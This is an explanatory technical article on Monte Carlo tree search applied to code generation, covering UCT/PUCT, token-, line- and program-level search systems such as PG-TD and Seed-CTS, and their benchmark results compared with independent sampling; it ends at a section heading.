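# Monte Carlo tree search for code generation and software engineering agents

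## What is Monte Carlo tree search, and how does it apply to code?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for making a series of choices when there are too many possible series to check one by one. In each trial, the search follows a path through a tree of choices, tries a new choice at the end of the path, scores the result and updates a record for every choice on the way. Later trials use the record to decide where to look next. Rémi Coulom coined the name in 2006, and the method soon changed computer Go, a game whose tree is too wide and deep for older techniques. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) records a win over a top professional on the small 9×9 board by 2009.

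Writing a program is also a long series of choices. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, and often only running the finished program shows whether it works. A large language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and doesn't revise earlier tokens on its own. Since 2023, researchers have combined MCTS with these models, using the test results of one attempt to guide the next. Some of these systems search over single tokens, and others over reasoning steps, whole programs or edits to a repository (the full set of files in a software project). They all use the same basic algorithm, which comes from a problem about slot machines.

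### The bandit problem

A gambler has a fixed number of plays on a row of slot machines. Each machine pays out at its own average rate, which the gambler does not know. Playing the machine with the best record so far risks missing a better one, and trying the others costs money if they really are worse. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, and they measure a playing policy by its regret: the expected loss from not playing the best machine every time. If the best machine pays μ* on average, machine *a* pays μ(a), and the policy plays machine *a* T(a) times in *n* plays, then

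regret = n·μ* − Σ μ(a)·E[T(a)]

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all machines.

Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a very simple rule achieves this rate for any payouts between 0 and 1. Their rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), plays every machine once and from then on plays whichever has the highest value of

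Q(a) + √(2 ln N / N(a))

Q(a) is the average payout of machine *a* so far, N(a) is the number of times the gambler has played it, and N is the total number of plays on all machines. The second term is an exploration bonus derived from a confidence interval. After N plays, the chance that a machine's true average lies above the whole sum is at most 1/N⁴, so the rule ranks machines by how good they could plausibly be. The bonus shrinks each time the gambler plays a machine and grows slowly while the gambler plays others, so UCB1 eventually returns to every machine.

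The guarantee is weak at small budgets. Auer and colleagues bound the expected number of plays on an inferior machine by 8 ln n / Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best machine's. For a large gap of 0.5 and 100 plays, the bound is about 147, which exceeds the total number of plays. In their experiments, a simpler policy that usually plays the current favourite and occasionally picks at random almost always performed best when well tuned, but it deteriorated quickly when poorly tuned.

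### From one choice to a tree

In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, put a separate bandit at every node of a search tree. The arms are the actions available at that node, and the payoff is the total reward of the path that runs through it. They named the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". The difficulty is that payoffs in a tree drift: as the search gets better at choosing lower down, the same action near the top starts to pay more. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that a bonus of the same shape still works with a suitable constant, and that the probability of ending up with the wrong first action falls to zero as the trials increase. In its usual form the rule selects the child with the highest

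UCT(a) = Q(a) + C · √(ln N / N(a))

Now N counts visits to the parent node, N(a) counts visits to child *a*, Q(a) is the child's average score, and C sets how much the search explores. Kocsis and Szepesvári write C as 2Cp. For rewards between 0 and 1, they use Cp = 1/√2, so C is √2 (about 1.41) and the formula matches UCB1 exactly. Papers scale the constant differently, so their values aren't always directly comparable. Browne and colleagues put an extra factor of 2 under the root, and they treat the constant differently in their formula and their pseudocode. As a result, Cp = 1/√2 is equivalent to C = 2 in the formula and C = 1 in the pseudocode.

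On random game trees with B actions per node and a depth of D, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) trials to settle on the correct move. If a similar law held for a program of 50 tokens with only three candidates for each, the search would need around 850 billion trials. They also note that UCT is useful only if the search returns to the same states, and that where it rarely does, performance falls to that of unselective sampling. Both points matter for code because the trees are enormous and search budgets are small.

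One remedy is to start with an opinion about which actions are promising. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, modified UCB1 to use a predictor that assigns every arm a weight before play begins, with weights that sum to 1. His rule subtracts a penalty from arms with low weights, and his bound on regret is proportional to 1/M*, where M* is the weight on the best arm. A predictor that gives the best arm 5% where it should have given 60% therefore loosens the guarantee twelvefold. The form in common use, PUCT, became standard through DeepMind's AlphaGo programs and handles the weights differently:

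PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the prior, the probability that a model assigns to action *a* before the search has tried it, and *c* plays the role of C. The prior multiplies the bonus here, so Rosin's proof does not apply. The prior is easy to get for code because a language model already produces a probability for every possible next token. Papers that apply tree search to code have changed both rules in many ways.

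### One pass of the search

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there isn't one, and the search can check programs against ten tests. A language model has proposed three opening lines. Branch A sorts the list, branch B sets up variables for the two largest values so far, and branch C removes duplicates by turning the list into a set. After ten trials, the six completed programs under A have passed 60% of the tests on average, and the three under B have passed 50%. The only program under C tried to access a set item by position, which Python doesn't allow, and crashed on all ten tests.

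Selection comes first. Starting at the root, the search applies its rule to the children of each node until it reaches one that it has not yet expanded. With C = 1.41 for UCT and c = 1 for PUCT, the scores at the root are these:

| Branch | Visits | Mean | Prior | UCT | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sort the list | 6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| B: track the two largest | 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
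| C: remove duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 0.08 |

For branch C, the UCT score is 0 + 1.41 × √(ln 10 / 1), or 2.14. UCT picks C, the only branch that has never succeeded, because a single failure is weak evidence. PUCT gives C a score of 0 + 0.05 × √10 / 2, or 0.08, and picks A. If the averages of A and B stayed the same, PUCT would not select C again until the parent had about 630 visits.

The example favors UCT because C happens to contain the right idea. If fifty poor branches replaced C, UCT would use fifty trials to visit each one once, while PUCT would leave nearly all of them unvisited. Which rule does better depends on how reliable the model's prior is.

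Suppose the search uses UCT to select C. In the expansion step, the model generates a few possible next lines, and the search adds each as a child of C. One of these lines sorts the values that remain after removing duplicates.

The next step is evaluation, which estimates the value of the new node even though it holds only part of a program. In games, the classical method is a playout, which finishes the game with random moves and checks who won. Here the model finishes the program by returning the second-to-last value. The completed program passes nine of ten tests, for a score of 0.9. It fails on a list with a single distinct value, where it crashes when it should return None.

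Backup passes that score up the tree, adding a visit to every node on the path and averaging the score into its value. Branch C now has two visits and a mean of 0.45, and the root's mean rises from 0.51 to 0.55. In the next cycle, UCT gives C 1.99, B 1.76 and A 1.49, so the search returns to C, where one failing case remains to be fixed.

One such pass is a rollout, but papers count rollouts in different ways, which affects any comparison of how much computation their methods use. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a rollout can reuse a finished program from an earlier rollout, in which case the model generates nothing new. A hundred rollouts may therefore require fewer than a hundred generations, or several hundred in a system that also has a model criticise each candidate.

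### Mean or maximum

The original UCT backs up the mean score. Zhang and colleagues instead back up the maximum, which is the score of the best program found anywhere below a node, and report better results. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists the maximum as the typical choice for code and averages or sums as typical for mathematics.

In the example, the choice between mean and maximum backup greatly affects how soon the search returns to branch C. After the successful pass, C has a mean of 0.45 and a maximum of 0.9. Suppose that the best programs under A and B scored 0.7 and 0.6, that nothing new turns up under either, and that the search now switches to PUCT with the same priors. With maximum backup, the search returns to C after two more visits to A. With mean backup, it doesn't return until the root has roughly 155 visits, because the early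 crash still has half the weight in C's mean.

Averaging scores reduces the effect of noise. In a game with random playouts, one lucky win is weak evidence that a position is good, but taking the maximum would score the position by that win alone. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested plain Monte Carlo planning with a minimax backup, which uses best values instead of averages, and it chose the wrong move more often than averaging did at the budgets they ran. Test results for a finished program are less noisy. A program that passes nine of ten tests today will normally pass the same nine tomorrow, so a maximum of 0.9 means the search has already found a program that passes 90% of the tests. This reasoning fails when the score is a model's estimate of quality, because taking the maximum then favours whichever candidate the model overrated most.

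### Writing code as a decision problem

Running MCTS requires defining states, actions, transitions and rewards. For competition problems, Zhang and colleagues define a state as the problem description plus the code written so far. An action adds one token from the model's vocabulary, and a special end token marks the program as complete. Transitions are deterministic, so the same state and token always give the same next state. The reward for a complete program is the fraction of available tests it passes, and the reward for an unfinished program is zero.

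Other systems keep this scheme but change the size of the step. Wei and colleagues distinguish trees whose nodes hold a partial chain of reasoning from trees whose nodes each hold a finished solution, where an action rewrites the whole answer. Smaller steps allow finer control and give more specific feedback about what went wrong than larger ones, but the tree has more nodes, grows deeper and takes more computation to search.

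Researchers tried MCTS on programs well before language models could help. White, Yoo and Singer (2015), in *The Programming Game*, used it to build formulas that fit data. Plain UCT did badly on all four of their problems, with about a million evaluations per run. Lim and Yoo (2016), in *Field Report*, used UCT to assemble Java bytecode, the low-level instructions that a Java machine executes, for six small tasks. Several runs solved the three easier tasks. No run solved the other three, even with 32,768 evaluations. Those tasks needed branching logic, for example to print the median of three integers. Most candidates would not execute unless Lim and Yoo restricted the search to instructions of compatible types, and the search tended to settle early on an instruction with mediocre scores. Parsert and Polgreen later trained policy and value functions to guide the search towards programs that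 satisfy a logical formula, and Carmon and Wolf (2023), in *Improved Tree Search for Automatic Program Synthesis*, worked from example inputs and outputs in small special-purpose languages. Researchers still study MCTS without a language model. Zhang and Peng (2025), in *Guiding Program Synthesis with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, propose it as a replacement for genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination.

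### How code differs from Go

White and colleagues conjecture that "programming is a one-player game". In Go, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply, but writing code involves no opponent, so a search over programs can drop the parts of MCTS that handle alternating turns.

A Go program also has to commit to one move after each search, then wait for its opponent's reply, so it needs a reliable ranking of its next moves. Browne and colleagues list several ways to make that final choice, such as taking the most visited move or the one with the highest average. A search over code can skip the ranking and return the best complete program found anywhere in the tree, as Zhang and colleagues do. This makes regret, the quantity that UCB1 keeps low, an odd target for code, because regret adds up the losses over all attempts and a programmer needs only one to succeed.

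Each attempt takes a lot of computation, though. Random moves in Go take almost none and always lead to a legal end position, but random tokens nearly always lead to a syntax error, so the search has to call a language model to finish the program and then run the tests. Searches for code are therefore much smaller. Kocsis and Szepesvári let their searches on game trees run to a million trials and beyond, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 generations per problem in their main comparison, and Wei and colleagues give 16 to 64 rollouts as typical for code. At that scale, the long-run guarantees of UCT are of little use.

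The other large difference is the number of actions. A full-sized Go board has 361 points, while GPT-2, one of the models Zhang and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Plain UCT tries every child of a node once before it tries any of them twice. Zhang and colleagues keep only the three most likely tokens at each node. This makes the tree manageable, but the search can never find a correct program that needs a token outside those three at some point.

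Code may be harder for MCTS than Go, even after these repairs. Browne and colleagues report an argument by Ramanujan and colleagues that UCT does poorly in games with many trap states, positions from which a loss is only a few moves away. Traps are common in chess and rarer in Go, which may partly explain why MCTS did so much better at Go. Code seems closer to chess in this respect because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a single wrong token can make a whole program fail.

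Lastly, the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas tests check only some of a program's behaviour. A search can therefore lead to a program that passes the tests but is still wrong.

### Tests, benchmarks and the rival method

Researchers guard against this by splitting the tests into public and hidden sets. The search can run the public tests while it looks for a solution, but it has no access to the hidden tests, which are used for grading. A program that passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones is called pseudo-correct. The share of tests made public varies widely. Programming contests usually show one or two examples per problem, but the APPS benchmark does not mark which of its tests are public, so Zhang and colleagues used half of them for the search and the other half for grading. Finding a correct program is easier with that much feedback than with only two examples.

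These are the benchmarks that recur in this literature:

- HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function header, a description and a few tests.
- MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Problems"), from Google, has 974 short tasks at beginner level with three tests each.
- APPS has 10,000 problems from programming websites, half of them for testing, at introductory, interview and competition level.
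- CodeContests, which DeepMind assembled for its AlphaCode system, has contest problems with public, private and machine-generated tests, and its test set has 165 problems.
- TACO has about 26,000 contest-style problems with labels for difficulty and for the algorithms involved, and sets 1,000 of them aside for testing.
- The SWE-bench family consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source repositories: 2,294 in the original set, 300 in the cheaper Lite subset and 500 in Verified, which human engineers screened for fairness.

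On SWE-bench a system has to edit an existing code base, and the score is the resolve rate, the share of issues whose patch passes the hidden tests. On the other benchmarks the usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw *n* programs, count the *c* correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

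which is the chance that a random batch of *k* from the *n* contains a correct program. With 3 correct programs out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. Some papers, Zhang and colleagues among them, also report the average share of hidden tests passed. That number runs much higher, since a program that fails one test in ten still earns 90%.

The *k* in pass@k counts the answers submitted for grading, not the computation used to produce them. A tree search that generates 256 programs and submits one reports its score as pass@1, and so does a model that generates only one program, even though the search generated 256 times as many.

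The fair baseline for tree search is independent sampling, also known as repeated sampling or best-of-N, which generates N programs separately, runs the public tests on all of them and submits the best. It needs no tree, and all the programs can be generated at once. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 256 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct program, which must then be recognised. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, the chance over 256 attempts is only 2.5%. Tree search can do better than independent sampling if the scores of failed programs help guide it to a working one within the same number of generations.

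## How does token-by-token search work?

Zhang and colleagues published Planning-Guided Transformer Decoding (PG-TD) in 2023 and describe it as the first system to combine tree search with a large language model for general-purpose code. They ran it on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), both very weak by current standards, but later token-level systems have kept most of the design.

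A language model supplies probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Beam search keeps the *b* most probable partial programs at every step and extends all of them, so with *b* = 1 it takes the most probable token each time. Neither decoder runs any code until a program is complete. PG-TD replaces the decoder with a tree search that tests complete programs during the search, without changing the model's weights.

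### One rollout of PG-TD

In one of Zhang and colleagues' example problems, the program must replace every character of a string with the letter x. Beam search produced a loop that changes a character to x only if it is already an x, and the program passed no tests. PG-TD's program changes every character that isn't an x and passed all the tests.

Suppose the search tree has reached the partial line `if s[i]`, and the model's three most likely next tokens are `==`, `!=` and `in`. A rollout then goes as follows.

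1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem description, the search uses a variant of PUCT to choose a child at each node until it reaches one with no children. Here that is the node ending in `if s[i]`.
2. **Expansion.** The search adds the three likeliest next tokens as children, all at once.
3. **Evaluation.** Beam search completes the program from the selected node, and the fraction of public tests that the result passes becomes the reward. With *b* = 1, the default, the completion follows `==` and produces the useless loop, which earns 0.
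4. **Backup.** Each ancestor keeps the highest reward found anywhere below it.

If the search returns to this point and selects `==`, it gets the same failing program again because the most likely continuation hasn't changed. If it selects `!=`, the model has to write a new ending, and the resulting program works.

With *b* = 1, the most likely child of any node always leads to the program that the search has already generated from that node. The search gets a new program only by choosing a less likely child, and each new generation tests one such choice.

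### The two caches

Zhang and colleagues use this repetition to save time. Their sequence cache stores finished programs, so when a selected node matches the beginning of a stored program, the search reuses that program and its score. A second cache, for the tree structure, stores the next-token probabilities that beam search computed while completing a program, so a later rollout that expands one of those positions can look them up.

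On the first 100 introductory problems in APPS, with GPT-2, the running time was 2,206 seconds without caches. The tree-structure cache alone cut it to 1,899 seconds, the sequence cache alone to 1,431, and both together to 1,312, or 41% less. The sequence cache saves more time because each hit avoids generating the rest of a program. The sequence cache doesn't affect the result when the beam width *b* is 1. With wider beams it is an approximation, since a fresh beam search from the later node might find a more probable program than the stored one.

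### Results at equal numbers of generations

The main baseline is independent sampling, which Zhang and colleagues call "sampling + filtering". Like PG-TD, it chooses from only the three most likely tokens at each step. Both methods get the same number of generations, not counting programs that PG-TD takes from its cache. The table gives the results for GPT-2. "Pass rate" is the average share of hidden tests passed, and "strict accuracy" is the share of problems on which the submitted program passes all of them.

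| Problem set | Generations | Pass rate, PG-TD | Pass rate, sampling | Strict accuracy, PG-TD | Strict accuracy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory | 256 | 26.70 | 25.19 | 13.10 | 13.80 |
| | 512 | 28.27 | 27.33 | 14.40 | 14.80 |
| APPS interview | 256 | 24.92 | 24.13 | 6.10 | 5.70 |
| | 512 | 26.13 | 25.75 | 6.63 | 6.97 |
| APPS competition | 256 | 12.89 | 11.92 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
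| | 512 | 13.74 | 12.09 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| CodeContests | 256 | 24.05 | 20.40 | 4.85 | 3.64 |
| | 512 | 25.91 | 21.57 | 4.85 | 4.24 |

PG-TD has the higher pass rate in every row, which is the metric it optimises. Strict accuracy is closer to what a programmer wants, and PG-TD's results on it are mixed. On the introductory problems at 256 generations, PG-TD solved seven fewer problems out of 1,000 than sampling did. It did better on the harder sets, but the counts are small. On CodeContests, PG-TD solved eight problems (4.85%) and sampling solved six.

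With one model, doubling the budget narrowed PG-TD's lead in pass rate on the two easier problem sets but widened it on the two harder ones. With the other, GPT-Neo, the lead shrank on all four sets, falling to 0.15 points on the introductory problems. Sampling also overtook PG-TD in strict accuracy on the interview problems with both models.

An analysis of failures on the introductory problems helps explain why the two measures disagree. Compared with sampling, PG-TD cut the share of tests that ended in a compilation error from 4.68% to 1.93%, and in a runtime error from 27.38% to 19.5%. Together, these errors fell by more than ten points, but the pass rate rose by only one or two, so most of the programs that no longer crashed must have printed wrong answers.

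Running tests during generation doesn't guarantee an improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sequential Monte Carlo method, which keeps 200 partial programs at a time, scores each by completing and testing it as PG-TD does, and favours the high scorers when it draws the next batch. It used the same feedback as PG-TD but didn't search a tree, and its pass rate was lower than plain sampling's on every problem set.

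### Why an early lead can vanish

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many programs each method generates and how many it submits, writing *n*@*k* for *n* submissions chosen from *k* programs. On the introductory problems, PG-TD scored 8.1% at 1@10, compared with 6.5% for sampling. At 1@100 the two were nearly equal, with 11.6% for PG-TD and 11.4% for sampling. Sampling scored higher at 5@100 (18.2% against 16.2%) and at pass@100 (28.3% against 27.3%).

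The gap between search and sampling must eventually narrow as both get more attempts. Suppose search doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 2% to 4%. After 10 attempts, search has a 34% chance of having solved the problem, against 18% for sampling. After 100 attempts, the figures are 98% and 87%. After 200, both are at least 98%, even though search is still twice as likely to succeed on each attempt.

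That can't explain why sampling moves ahead. A likelier reason is variety. Independent samples keep reaching different parts of the space of programs, while PG-TD returns to branches that have already scored well and tries small departures from them. If a flawed approach passes nine of ten public tests, its branch keeps a value of 0.9 however many of its descendants fail. PG-TD's *k* programs also come from its first *k* rollouts, including those that reuse a cached program, so 100 rollouts can yield fewer than 100 different programs. (They cost fewer than 100 generations too, so this comparison is somewhat harsh on PG-TD.)

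One experiment supports the explanation. Zhang and colleagues replaced beam search in the evaluation step with random sampling, so that completions from the same path could differ. On the first 500 introductory problems, sampling had lower strict accuracy than beam search at 128 generations (13.8% against 14.4%), but higher accuracy at 256 (15.4% against 14.8%) and 512 (17.2% against 15.6%). The most likely completion is a good first guess, but varied guesses find more correct programs when hundreds of attempts are available. Adding variety by widening the tree didn't work as well, because a fourth child at each node mostly wasted generations on unlikely tokens.

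Both methods often failed to pick a correct program even when they had generated one. With 100 candidates per problem (pass@100), each method generated at least one program that passed the hidden tests on more than 27% of problems, but with a single submission each solved fewer than 12%.

### How much comes from the tests

PG-TD depends heavily on having tests to run. On the first 500 introductory problems with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues changed the number of public tests:

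| Public tests | Pass rate | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (beam search only) | 13.61 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 23.27 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 33.02 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 32.99 | 14.2 |
| Half of all tests (10.44 on average) | 37.71 | 14.8 |

Three tests were enough for most of the improvement in strict accuracy. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because each test made public is removed from the hidden set, and a smaller hidden set is easier to pass in full. The experiment also doesn't report results for independent sampling, which would also benefit from extra tests, so the rise from 4.2% to 14.8% combines the effects of the tests, repeated attempts and the tree search.

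Both experiments on Codex, an OpenAI model much stronger than GPT-2, have the same problem, because they compare PG-TD with a single beam search that never ran a test. In the first, limits on OpenAI's interface restricted Zhang and colleagues to the first 100 introductory problems, where PG-TD raised strict accuracy from 14% to 31%. In the second, they had Codex write the tests as well as the code for some HumanEval problems, and accuracy rose from 26.82% to 74.53%. Those tests were imperfect, since correct human solutions passed them on only 72.56% of problems. The results show that PG-TD works with a stronger model, but not whether Codex needed a tree or just more attempts and a way to check them.

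The reward can include more than the pass rate. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average program shrank from 248 to 191 characters, while the pass rate fell only slightly, from 23.14% to 22.82%. They also rewarded comments, but they capped the bonus and kept the length penalty because a simple bonus for each comment line would lead the search to fill programs with repeated, meaningless comments.

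### The cost in time

Comparing the methods by number of generations doesn't account for parallelism. Independent samples can run in parallel, while a basic tree search has to score one program before it chooses where to look next. Zhang and colleagues still found that PG-TD had a higher pass rate than sampling at equal computation time on the introductory problems, but they note that the result depends on the implementation and on how much of the work runs in parallel.

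In *TreeCoder*, Princis, Sharma and David (2025) built several decoders on a common framework, which makes their speeds easier to compare. They ran CodeLlama-7B on MBPP and gave each decoder the same checks: public tests, valid syntax and no comments. On average, sampling five candidates in parallel took 3.2 seconds and solved 60.7% of problems, while token-level MCTS took 78.4 seconds and solved 65.3%. MCTS expanded about 3.5 times as many nodes as sampling, and each expansion took about seven times as long.

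Princis and colleagues then set a soft limit of 10 seconds per problem and tuned each decoder on a separate set of 50 problems. MCTS fell to 50.4%, behind sampling at 55.7% and barely above a single unchecked sample at 49.6%. With the larger CodeLlama-13B, MCTS solved 25.5% of problems, while sampling solved 65.0%. A time limit hurts MCTS, especially with a slow model, because the search may stop before it has completed a single good program.

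### Seed-CTS

The models used in PG-TD could solve few contest problems by any method. *Seed-CTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) tried token-level search with much better models, chiefly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It tested the search on the 245 medium and 151 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

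Seed-CTS uses PG-TD's selection rule but backs up the mean reward. It adds five children at each expansion and completes programs by random sampling, which avoids the repetition in PG-TD. The reward is either the fraction of tests passed or, in a stricter version, 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Some runs also prompt the model to write a plan before the code. The plan is part of the same string of tokens, so the search can change the approach as well as the program.

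On the hard problems the 32-billion-parameter model did as follows:

| Rollouts | Mean generations per problem | Solved | Mean generations with a plan | Solved with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 14.5% | 17 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 29 | 17.9% | 33 | 25.7% |
| 16 | 68 | 21.2% | 66 | 27.8% |
| 32 | 122 | 27.8% | 115 | 31.1% |
| 64 | 242 | 30.5% | 229 | 35.1% |

Independent samples from the same model reached 12.3% at pass@10, 17.4% at pass@50 and 19.7% at pass@100. Comparing the search's 30.5% with 19.7% is uneven because the search used an average of 242 generations per problem, against 100 for independent sampling. Unsolved problems may have received more, about 320 each, since the counts are consistent with a search that uses up to five generations per rollout and stops once it solves a problem.

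The comparison at 16 rollouts is fairer because the search uses at most about 80 generations. It solved 21.2% of the problems, against 19.7% for 100 samples, a difference of about two problems. The advantage was clearer on the medium problems, where 16 rollouts solved 72.0% and 100 samples solved 68.3%. It was also clearer with the weaker DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 14.6% of the hard problems with 16 rollouts and 8.0% with 100 samples. Seed-CTS therefore provides better evidence than PG-TD that token-level tree search can beat sampling without using more generations.

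The strength of that evidence depends on which tests supplied the reward. Wang and colleagues write that they normally use all the public tests, but their formulas define the reward over the full test suite, which includes the hidden tests. If the search saw only public tests, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because pass@100 doesn't require the sampler to choose one program to submit. If the search also saw the hidden tests, part of its lead may come from guidance that the independent samples lacked.

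Wang and colleagues also tried to isolate what the tree contributes. For each hard problem, they added the best path found by a search with a 14-billion-parameter model to the prompt, then drew ordinary samples. Pass@1 rose by 25.5% in relative terms and pass@100 by 19%. The opening tokens clearly help, but the search chose them using test results on the same problems, so some of the gain comes from information about the answer.

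The planning prompt also raised the score on hard problems from 21.2% to 27.8% at 16 rollouts, with slightly fewer generations. This gain was larger than the search's gain over 100 independent samples. At 64 rollouts the score reached 35.1%, close to the 36.6% that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini got with one answer per problem, but the search needed an average of 229 generations.

### Access to token probabilities

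Both PG-TD and Seed-CTS need access to the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which determine a node's children and how strongly the selection rule favours each one. They also need the model to be able to continue any unfinished program from exactly its last token. Open-weight models allow both, but many current interfaces to closed models don't.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the model's reasoning is turned off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface has a field for token probabilities, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists it as always empty. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also return an error if a developer supplies the beginning of the answer, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Earlier Claude models accepted this, and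 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for enforcing a format.

A developer can still paste half a program into the prompt and ask a closed model to finish it, but the model may rewrite that half. Without token probabilities, the search also has no prior for the next token. Searching in larger steps avoids much of this difficulty. In *From Token to Line* (2025), each node adds a whole line of code, and the model completes the program so that the public tests can run.

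## What changes when the tree holds thoughts or whole programs?

A solution of 200 tokens might have 20 lines and follow a plan with four steps. To hold that solution, the tree must be 200 levels deep if each node adds a token, 20 if each node adds a line, and four if each node adds a step of the plan. If each node holds a complete program, the first level already holds complete attempts, and deeper levels hold revisions of them.

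Depth matters because search budgets are small. With 16 expansions, a token-level search can choose at most the first 16 tokens of a 200-token program, and the model fills in the rest. If each step is a line or part of a plan, the same number of expansions can cover most of the lines or the whole plan. But larger steps take more computation. A token-level search gets a node's children from the model's next-token probabilities with almost no extra computation, while every child in a tree of programs takes a full generation. There are also too many possible plans or programs to list, so the search samples a few from the model and may miss the right one.

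Node size also affects what a score means. A node in a tree of tokens or lines holds the beginning of a program, and its score comes from one possible ending. In a tree of complete programs, the tests score the node itself, but the next revision may change any part of it. Wei and colleagues describe this as a change from looking for the best path to looking for the best node. Scores in a tree of complete programs help the search only if good programs tend to have good revisions.

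The earlier example program finds the second-largest distinct value in a list by removing duplicates, sorting the rest and returning the second-to-last value. It scored 0.9 because it crashes when the list has only one distinct value. The systems below would repair it in different ways.

### Searching line by line

LSR-MCTS, the line-by-line search in *From Token to Line*, is based on the observation that when a model predicts the next token, it tends to give unusually high attention weights to earlier tokens that end lines.

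To expand a node, the model writes three complete programs that continue the lines fixed so far. The first new line of each program becomes a child node, and the rest of the program stays attached for testing. In the example, the search has to go back to the line that sorts the values and find a next line that checks how many values there are. The three samples may not include such a line, so LSR-MCTS also prompts the model to correct any node that scores below 0.5, as well as the last node on the current path, and adds each correction as an extra child.

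*From Token to Line* compares four versions at 100 rollouts each, with PG-TD as the plain token-level search. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Search | CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | CodeLlama-7B, CodeContests | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-4, CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 42.2 | 8.9 | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| Tokens with corrections | 43.5 | 9.3 | 89.7 | 14.9 |
| Lines | 43.8 | 9.2 | 89.7 | 15.2 |
| Lines with corrections | 45.7 | 9.8 | 90.6 | 16.2 |

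Searching over lines scored higher than searching over tokens in every column, but not by much. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so with GPT-4 the change from tokens to lines gained less than one problem. Each rollout in LSR-MCTS also generates three programs plus any corrections, while one in the original form of PG-TD generates at most one, so some of the gain may come from the extra programs.

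### Whole programs with written feedback

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, a method for writing code, answering questions and shopping on a simulated website. For code, each node holds a complete program and the results of running it, stored as text. The model can use this text to find problems that a score of 0.9 doesn't identify, such as a function that crashes on a list with one distinct value.

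In LATS, the model first writes a few of its own tests, because the benchmark's tests are only for grading. UCT then selects a node, and the model writes five new programs with the earlier attempt and its test results in the prompt. The reward is the share of the model's tests that a program passes, and LATS averages it into the ancestors' values. After a failure, the model also writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead, which is included in later prompts. In the example, it might write that the function assumes two distinct values and should return None when there is only one. The search runs for up to eight iterations, or 40 programs, and submits the program with the highest value.

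Zhou and colleagues measured each component's contribution mainly on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. On 100 questions, LATS answered 63% correctly. Without reflection it answered 58%, and with depth-first search in place of MCTS it answered 42%. These figures may not apply to code, because the system learned after each HotPotQA attempt whether its answer was correct, which is a much more reliable signal than tests that a model writes for itself.

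Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, give the model different instructions for different kinds of failure. They wanted programs that simulate an environment, such as a game or a robot, accurately enough for another system to plan with. Each node of their search, GIF-MCTS, holds a complete program, but only its opening lines are fixed, two more than in its parent. The search chooses among three actions:

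- **Generate** keeps the fixed lines and writes a new ending.
- **Improve** shows the model the whole program and a case it got wrong, then asks for an explanation and a rewrite.
- **Fix** shows the model a program that crashed, together with the error message.

A program that crashes scores zero, so ordinary UCT would tend to abandon it even if one wrong character caused the crash. GIF-MCTS gives it a temporary value of 0.99, which in effect forces at least one attempt at repair. The value falls with each failed repair and reaches zero after three. GIF-MCTS leaves this temporary value out of the ancestors' averages, so a broken program can't raise the estimated value of its whole branch.

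Dainese and colleagues removed each search action in turn on their 18 environments, using Llama 3 70B and 50 model calls per environment. In the harder group, where the environments take continuous inputs such as forces, the full method's programs predicted the environment's behavior with an accuracy of 0.38. Accuracy fell to 0.34 without improve, 0.25 without generate and 0.21 without fix. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But other data from these environments also suggest that improving working programs was a poor use of calls, since improve accounted for 35% of all search actions but only 5% of those on the path to the best program.

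### Searching over plans

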